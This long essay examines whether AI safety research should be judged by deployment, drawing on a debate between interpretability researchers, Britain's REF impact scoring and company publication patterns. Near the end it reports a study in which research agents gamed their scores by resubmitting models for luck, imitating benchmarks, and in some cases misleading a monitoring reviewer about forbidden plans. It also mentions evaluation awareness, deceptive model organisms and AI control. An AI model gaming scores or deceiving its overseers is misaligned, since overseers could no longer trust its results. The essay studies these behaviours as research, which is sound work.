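A better definition requires the researcher to be able to name a decision about a system, say who would make it, and explain how the result could change it. Other researchers may need to build on the result before it reaches that decision, although each extra step makes its effect less certain. This definition includes the negative result and the warning to users, but excludes the small improvements in sparse autoencoders' reconstruction error.

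### Whether anyone can forecast a breakthrough

Adoption is hard to observe mostly because of limited access, which audits could solve, but it is difficult to forecast even with full access.

A path from research to practical use is easy to describe, but forecasts of impact can be wrong, whether hopeful or sceptical. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives a one-sentence theory of change for pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers apply their skills to concrete problems and so quickly develop monitoring and control tools, with measurable effects on problems such as hidden goals. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* disputed that interpretability would help people predict future systems or audit models for deception. Anthropic later used interpretability in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which counts somewhat against the doubt about audits,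 though the experiment concerned the model's awareness of tests rather than deception in general.

The comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post in which Neel Nanda's team set out its new approach, include a long argument about forecasting the impact of research. The researcher Richard Ngo objected to the post's focus on theories of change, comparative advantage and work that becomes useful within ten years. He thought this reasoning steers people away from important science, which open-ended curiosity often drives. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he said it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

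Rohin Shah, who heads work on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that anyone who thinks such work can succeed should generally prefer it. He named several approaches that could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring models' written reasoning and AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. He accepted that people might not know in advance that these had solved the problem. Another participant didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought incremental work could still reduce risk a great deal. A completely new approach might achieve more or waste a lot of time.

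Ngo then said that he had conflated two things when he called the work he doubted "marginalist". One was work that mainly pays off in politics, such as frightening demonstrations and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). The other was an engineering style of alignment research. He wanted more science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that people would know in advance to be sound.

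He also doubted that much of the field helps. Only interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of how an agent reasons and acts) seemed robustly good to him. He couldn't tell whether RLHF, evaluations and nearly all governance work helped, hurt or made no difference. Shah agreed that almost any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he expected the work as a whole to lower risk substantially.

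Shah also found it odd that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50% while expecting so little from engineering. He thinks of success in a complex situation as a logistic curve:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the chance of a good outcome, and x measures everything people do to improve it. The curve of P against x is steepest in the middle, where P is 50%. Raising x by 0.1 from there increases P to about 52.5%. If P is 2%, the same increase in x raises P to about 2.2%. Someone who thinks the outcome is uncertain should therefore expect ordinary improvements to matter more than someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain.

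Shah listed some ways the argument could fail. The world might be either almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed, or people might be unable to tell improvements from mistakes. The second possibility resembles Ngo's worry about work that could do good or harm. The curve doesn't help a researcher who doesn't know whether a project raises or lowers x.

Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, but that the rise of deep learning put this on hold in favour of results that were easier to measure. He admitted that this answer wasn't fully satisfactory. If his history is right, it also partly supports the other side, because pursuing measurable results produced far more powerful systems. The same approach may not produce safer ones, because many safety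 benchmarks don't track safety.

Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, because equally curious people who found nothing are mostly forgotten. TRACES had the same weakness. Some important work did have a theory of change. Paul Christiano had reasons for developing RLHF well before it became a product, although the fullest account of them comes from 2023, when he already knew the outcome.

Ngo's objection still defeats the third premise for some research. Shah gave a reason to prefer incremental work, but not a way to forecast breakthroughs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration, and that its members disagree about how much priority to give it. The team's practical answer is the early check on exploratory work, after which researchers with nothing to show can continue for one more limited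 period and should then stop. The right period depends on the work, so somebody developing a new kind of model would need longer than a few weeks.

This gives a funder some control over exploratory research without requiring a forecast. It could also end a project that needed one more year without anyone finding out.

### Systems that do not exist yet

A safeguard can work on every current model and fail on a more capable one. Nobody can yet adopt research aimed at those later models.

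The most direct way to find out whether a very capable AI is safe would be to give it enough power to take over and see what it does. In a comment collected in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah notes that this was never an option, which is why researchers use proxies that give results sooner. Adoption can't replace that test, because a company that uses a method today shows that it is practical with today's models but learns little about how it would work on a model that could outwit the company's staff.

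Evaluation awareness is an example of a problem that researchers anticipated. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they had theorised about it for many years, but apart from minor cases nobody observed it before 2025. An evaluator who looked for adopters of this theory in 2022 would have found few or none. In 2025, Anthropic had to work out how far evaluation awareness had distorted its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

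The theory's contribution is harder to judge. Sonnet 4.5 referred to the tests so openly that Anthropic would surely have noticed something even without it. The earlier work probably made it easier to see why a perfect score might be misleading.

Researchers who start early can also prepare for the wrong system. Nanda's team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. But when the team wrote its post, it thought too little was known about what such models would look like to study the problem productively. Less than a year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose reported looped design raised a similar concern. Research begun in 2025 might have helped developers monitor Astra, or it might have been useless because it was based on a different design.

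Researchers can use current models to imitate some future difficulties. For example, people may one day have to supervise a system whose answers they can't judge. To study this now, a team could show a model's answers only to a weaker model, without reading them itself. If the team can still work out what the stronger model is doing, it has some evidence that its method would help when people are less capable than the system they supervise.

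Shah is fairly optimistic about learning from such work. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded the week the post appeared, he said he expects people to see problems coming. They can already make progress by trial and error on interpretability and on supervising systems more capable than they are. He accepts some risk that methods will stop working when AI systems become powerful enough to take over, a point at which nobody will have evidence from use to rely on.

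In the post, Nanda's team takes a similar view and expects the first truly dangerous systems to look roughly like current language models, at least if they arrive soon. If the systems turn out to be very different, most other experimental safety research would lose value too. The team suggests that people who expect very different systems work on questions that have stayed relevant for years across different designs.

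Some people in the field see the lack of a current adopter as an advantage. If a problem appears only in more powerful systems, solving it does little to improve today's products, so the research is less likely to speed up AI development. But nobody knows for sure which problems will appear only in those systems.

An analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026 gives a rough idea of how much safety research depends on having the most capable models. Its author collected 521 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted 477 of them into four groups:

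| What the main result needed | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 59 | 12.4% |
| Models behind the frontier | 248 | 52.0% |
| Models behind the frontier, though stronger ones improved the work | 157 | 32.9% |
| A frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

Influential papers were more likely to need a frontier model. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% did. Subjects also differed widely. None of the 43 theory papers needed a frontier model or gained much from one, while most work on evaluations gained from stronger models.

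The author checked ten of the classifications by hand. The language model's classifications matched the author's on five and were off by one group on the other five. But none of the ten was in the frontier group, so the check doesn't measure how often the model misses such papers. If it wrongly left out 3% of the other 464, the true number would be about 27, or just under 6% of the total. The author also reran a sample of 100 papers with instructions that leaned one way or the other, and the share needing a frontier model stayed between 0% and 5%. Such papers therefore seem rare, at least among published ones. The collection leaves out unpublished work inside the laboratories, where one would expect the most research of this kind.

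This is good news for university groups, because it suggests they can make real findings without access to the newest systems. But the analysis covers only where researchers first established a result, not whether it holds on later models. A method demonstrated on a small model in 2023 belongs in the second group whether or not it works on anything released since. Nearly two-thirds of the collection is in the first two groups, so for much of the field it is still unclear whether the results hold on later models.

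Before a new model comes out, a research team could publish a prediction of how well its method will work on that model, then test the method after the release. A few correct predictions in a row would be better evidence about how the method will work on the next model than any number of companies using it on the current one. Even after a long run of correct predictions, the next could be wrong if the new model differs from its predecessors in some important way.

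### The version that survives

The objections leave a narrower argument:

1. Research that people fund as safety work should reduce harm from AI systems, which can mean keeping some of them out of use.
2. It does this by changing what somebody does with a system, whether that person is a developer, a tester, a regulator or a user. Other researchers may come in between.
3. Evaluators can judge this well for methods that are ready for current systems, provided they can see the records. For future systems they have to rely on proxies and on how well results carry over from one model to the next. For exploratory work they can check whether an explanation makes correct predictions, but they can't forecast its use.

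It follows that evidence of use should count heavily for methods that are ready to use. A lack of use should count against such a method only if the people who could adopt it have had a fair chance to try it. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that a method has a 30% chance of being one that lowers risk:

| Situation | Chance of adoption if it lowers risk | Chance of adoption if it doesn't | Evaluator's estimate after adoption | Evaluator's estimate after no adoption |
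|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers have looked at the method | 20% | 5% | 63% | 27% |
| Several developers have tried it | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |

Adoption raises the estimate in both rows. Lack of adoption hardly changes it in the first row, because when few developers have looked at a method, it usually goes unused even if it is good. In the second row, lack of adoption lowers the estimate from 30% to 9%. Before cutting funding for a method that nobody uses, a funder should therefore ask whether any developer has tried it.

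Even for a theorem or an early study of future systems, the funder can ask which decision the work might eventually change. A good answer is a reason to support the work, but a vague answer from an excellent researcher is a weaker reason to refuse, because the people who make the largest discoveries may not be able to give a better one.

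## What changes when deployment is rewarded

The fourth premise in the argument for judging by deployment is that rewarding research for its path to use improves the research people do. This is a claim about how researchers respond to incentives, so the best evidence would come from somewhere that has rewarded use for years. Since 2014, British universities have competed for public money partly on how their research is used.

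### How Britain scores impact

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a national assessment in which expert panels grade the research of UK universities about every seven years. The results inform how funding bodies distribute around £2 billion a year, according to REF 2029 (2026), the team running the next round. The University of Warwick's *Impact Assessment in the Research Excellence Framework* lists that round's weights as 25% for impact, 55% for research outputs such as papers, and 20% for strategy, people and research environment. If funding followed these weights exactly, about £500 million a year would depend on impact.

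Impact here means an effect outside academia. Departments claim it in case studies of up to 2,200 words, which describe a change and explain how the department's research led to it. Each case study also lists up to ten outside sources that could confirm its claims. Panels score each case for reach and significance. Imperial College London describes reach as the extent and diversity of the beneficiaries, and significance as how far their outcomes have improved.

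Suppose a chatbot company screens prompts with a probe that a computer science department developed. The department would have to explain how and when the company started using the probe, and who is better off as a result. Someone at the company would probably have to confirm this account.

The rules that REF 2029 (2025) published in December 2025 address several problems that a funder of AI safety research would also face. (The final guidance came out in November 2026, and REF 2029's *Guidance on Submission* mentions a forthcoming list of that month's changes.) One problem is judging what would have happened without the research. The rules require a "distinct and material contribution", so that without the research the impact would have been significantly smaller or would not have happened. If several departments pass this test for the same impact, each can claim it, and their claims can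 add up to more than the whole impact. The same can happen with a chain of papers that are all necessary.

The impact also has to fall between August 2020 and July 2028, and the research has to date from 2008 or later, so the gap can be at most about 20 years. The 2021 round allowed a similar gap, with research from 2000 onwards and impact up to July 2020, according to the University of St Andrews. Most of the basic research in TRACES, the American study of five innovations, would have been too old to count.

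The biggest change in REF 2029 is that the research behind a case study no longer has to be rated at least two stars out of four. It only has to meet the REF's definition of research. The REF dropped the threshold because it was burdensome and excluded valuable local research. This would help careful replications, which reviewers may mark down as unoriginal, but it also lets a department earn impact credit for a method that a company adopted on weak evidence.

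### What departments leave out

A department with 50 full-time researchers submits four case studies. It picks its strongest examples, which don't have to represent its research as a whole. This protects long-term work, because most of the staff can study problems with no foreseeable user as long as a few colleagues have work that makes a strong case study.

It also means that people can learn little from the score about the department's other projects. Three departments that each have four equally useful projects could receive the same impact score even if nobody has used the first department's other projects, 40 of the second's have been moderately useful, and four of the third's have done serious harm.

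REF 2029 counts the prevention of harm as impact, but the case study has no section for harm that the research caused (which some researchers call "grimpact"), and universities have no reason to volunteer it. If a British university had invented RLHF, it could truthfully describe the many people who now have more helpful chatbots, and leave out sycophancy and the dispute over whether the method brought dangerous AI closer. Panels judge a case on the information in it, without gathering more or relying on what their members already know, so leaving out the harm probably wouldn't lower the university's score.

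Departments seem to respond to small details of the form. A REF 2029 consultation found that some had held back potentially excellent cases centred on public engagement because the template had no specific question about it. This is good evidence that the scoring affects which cases universities submit, but much weaker evidence that it affects which research they do.

People often complain about how much work case studies take. Besides removing the quality threshold, REF 2029 has cut the minimum for the smallest departments from two case studies to one, and urges everyone to write less than the limit allows. Besides the writing, somebody has to stay in touch with users for years and collect their statements. A large university can employ people to do this, but a safety group of three researchers would have to take the time from its research.

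Defenders can point to several benefits. Taxpayers get an account of the research they funded. The REF has also recognised public engagement, which Britain's National Co-ordinating Centre for Public Engagement found in around half of the case studies from previous rounds, though some people worry that panels rate this work lower because its effects are harder to demonstrate than economic ones. The new forms also have space to name technicians and other staff who contributed, although this doesn't affect the score.

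REF 2029 also argues that universities have increasingly shown how their research benefits society. But a university with a financial reason to find examples of such benefits will find more of them whether or not its research has become more beneficial. It is difficult to separate better reporting from greater benefit because the impact score began to apply to all British universities at the same time, which left no similar group without it for comparison.

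### If AI companies became the judges

A British university department can look for users among hospitals, councils, charities and firms, but only a handful of companies could use a new method for training frontier models. If funders scored such methods by adoption, those companies would in effect be grading the researchers, and a sensible research group would work on whatever the companies' engineers already wanted.

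Engineers have good reasons to want methods that are cheap and fit their existing product. A filter that takes a week to install would therefore have an advantage over a training method that takes a year to develop and makes the model slower, even if the training method would prevent far more harm. Funders who reward deployment would also make safetywashing more profitable.

Researchers inside a company would find it easier to demonstrate use than outsiders, who may not know that the company tried their method. Personal contact could partly make up for this, but Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and universities in their study.

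Some adoption also has to stay secret so that attackers can't learn from it, and a funder who counts only public evidence would give it no credit. REF 2029 partly solves this problem by accepting confidential case studies, binding its panels to secrecy and using assessors with security clearance for classified work. But the university needs the sponsoring organisation's permission to submit a confidential case, which gives the adopter another way to help or hinder the researcher.

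This discourages criticism. A researcher who needs a statement from a company next spring has a reason to soften any criticism of its models this autumn, even if the company never threatens anyone.

Rewarding deployment could be especially bad for safety tests. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that companies may prefer outside testers whose evaluations are easier to pass, much as a business may prefer a lenient auditor. Suppose a strict test catches 80% of dangerously flawed models but only 20% of companies will use it, while a lenient test catches 20% and 60% of companies will use it. If flawed models are equally common at all the companies, the strict test catches 16% of them overall and the lenient test 12%, yet the lenient test is three times as successful when judged by adoption.

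### What companies have chosen to study

Hardly anyone in AI safety has tried rewarding deployment, so these are predictions. Companies' own research gives an indirect check on them, because companies already have commercial reasons to prefer work they can use.

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also considered how each type of research might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Eight of their eleven categories show the pattern:

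| Type of research | Share of papers | Main incentives for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 39% | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 24% | Little effect on customers, but attracts technical staff and may lead to better designs |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 13% | Allows use in higher-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Helps satisfy regulators and support claims of safety |
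| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | 3% | Unlikely to improve products soon |
| Model organisms (small models deliberately built to misbehave) | 1% | Could cause alarm, regulation or legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0% | Useful for AI agents, but it is unclear whom to blame for failures |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) | 0% | May allow riskier models to be used |

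The largest share went to the research with the clearest benefit for products. Within that category, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods close to RLHF over more speculative ones such as debate, because the benefits would come sooner and be more certain. Interpretability fits this pattern less well. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which Delaney and colleagues suggest may have more to do with the company's values and history than with commercial incentives.

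The counts of zero may understate the companies' research. The method counted papers only if they appeared on a company's website or had a first author from the company, and it assigned each paper to a single category. Some relevant Google DeepMind work on interacting agents didn't meet these criteria. Delaney and colleagues also thought companies would leave a good deal of robustness research unpublished to keep attackers from learning from it.

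Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up control if outside researchers showed that it was promising. By 2026, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had listed it among the approaches that could prevent a catastrophe, and OpenAI was monitoring all outside use of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, a safeguard of the same general kind. A funder who judged control research in July 2024 by how much the companies had published on it would have had no reason to support it.

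The prediction that companies would continue to neglect model organisms has been less accurate, at least for Anthropic. The company's experiment with a model that learned to cheat, and then to deceive and sabotage, was arguably model organisms research. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, since Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach.

The later count by Strauss and colleagues allows a comparison with universities. Companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Their figures for some of the high-risk topics give a more detailed picture than the overall shares of 4% and 6%:

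| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Accuracy is the exception, because companies wrote almost as many papers about it as universities did, despite writing less than half as many papers overall. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact or writes code that doesn't run, so a company loses money if it ignores the problem, whereas misinformation mostly hurts people other than the customer. The numbers are small, but they fit the prediction that companies favour research on faults that make the product worse.

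Developers often adopt research that applies before release, such as RLHF, which shapes a model before anyone uses it. A study of whether chatbots make lonely teenagers lonelier gives engineers no component to install. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on the relationships people form with chatbots. Rewarding adoption could therefore draw researchers further away from studying what happens to users after deployment.

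Neither count can show that commercial incentives caused the pattern. Company researchers may publish on alignment because they are good at it, or because their employer lets them publish on alignment but not on lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a long-standing concern with existential risk, which leads people to see the model itself as the main danger. Researchers with that concern might choose the same topics even if their company had no products to sell.

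In a rough check using language models, Strauss and colleagues found that only about 15–35% of papers on testing dealt substantively with models after release, and that universities and companies were about equally likely to write such papers. University researchers have no product to sell, but they often lack the data to study one in use. A funder could test how rewarding adoption affects research by telling a random half of its grant holders that adoption would count towards their next grant, then comparing what the two halves choose to study.

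### Research scored automatically

AI agents that do research make it easier to see what a score does by itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to run agents that try to fix one fault in a small open model. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic. They chose ten faults that already have public benchmarks, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The process works like this:

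1. Five agents read a survey of earlier research and the results so far.
2. Each agent chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper. It can't change the paper after seeing the result.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
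5. A separate program scores the trained model, and all five agents can see the result.

The agents repeat this for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop improving. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model scores 0.4 before training and 0.7 after, the method has closed half the gap to 1. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these fractions (the nth root of the product of n fractions) over three to five benchmarks. This penalises uneven results. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap has an ordinary average of about 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, so it scores lower than one that closes 0.5 on all three. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero.

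The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten faults. For each fault, the top method also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Chen and colleagues used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen methods with Petri, which simulates longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These methods beat the untrained model in almost every Petri comparison and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

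Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the best would look about five points better than it was. A company that tries many safeguards and reports the one with the best trial can overstate how well it works in the same way.

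Chen and colleagues also let agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The winning dataset contained only about 2,400 examples. But in this experiment the agents were trying to raise the Petri score itself, so it was not an independent test. The early model had also already received some alignment training.

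### What kept the scores honest

Chen and colleagues reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three among methods for the same fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

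The low rate is encouraging, but it includes only detected cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, checked the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the researcher and its inspectors may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues also point out that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Using several benchmarks also mattered, because the result did not generalise when the agents worked to improve only one. Funders who reward use could likewise measure more than the number of adopters, which is easy to raise, for instance by making a test easier to pass. It is harder to increase adoption, improve performance on later models and avoid side effects all at once, particularly if an outsider measures one of these without announcing it in advance.

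Good benchmarks don't exist for every problem. The agents have no score to improve if nobody has noticed a failure yet, or if it appears only after an AI system has worked for days. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI agents detect, which would leave people confident in an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues had checkable measures for the ten faults, but these were only stand-ins for behaviour in deployment. The team also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

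The agents also tended to settle on one approach for each fault. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer some answers to others. Scores kept rising, so this isn't necessarily bad. Chen and colleagues also ran extra agents whose methods had to pass a novelty check. The winning method for power seeking did much better on Petri than without the check, while the one for sycophancy did worse. With one run for each fault, this is only weak evidence that making researchers avoid the obvious approach sometimes helps.

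### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to protect research without a current user is to reserve money for it. A funder could set aside a fifth of its budget for theory and work on future systems, and judge that work without counting adoption. But such funds are easy to close. Research England, which distributes public research money to English universities, is ending three targeted funds for research culture, participatory research and policy work after six years, according to Times Higher Education's *Research England to close schemes in overhaul of targeted funding*. Its main quality-based grants will continue. A theorist who needs ten years would be safer with a long grant from the main budget, but the funder would then find it harder to move the money if the theory proved unproductive.

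Funders can also count more kinds of adopter. Research should earn credit when a government institute uses a test or a small developer installs a filter, even if no frontier laboratory is interested. Researchers would then depend less on the goodwill of a few companies and could criticise them more freely. Funders would have to do more checking, because researchers could easily find a friendly start-up to sign a statement that it uses a filter it never runs.

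Negative results deserve credit when they could prevent a bad decision. Otherwise, a researcher rewarded for adoption has good reason to keep quiet about a safeguard that fails. Sharing results may have other benefits. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents working on sycophancy from seeing each other's results, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though this was again a single run.

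Paying for every failure would encourage people to test ideas nobody expected to work. A funder could limit this by asking developers which methods they are considering, then paying researchers a fixed fee to test those. The researchers would publish their test plan before starting, as the agents had to. Developers would have to reveal some of their plans, and the funder would sometimes pay for an experiment that only confirms what everyone already believed.

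The form for claiming credit for an adopted method should have a separate section on harm. Claimants should have to report known side effects there, and outsiders should be able to add evidence. People wrongly blocked by a filter, for example, may know about its failures before its inventors do. Some of the outside evidence would be wrong or come from rivals, so the funder would need staff to examine it.
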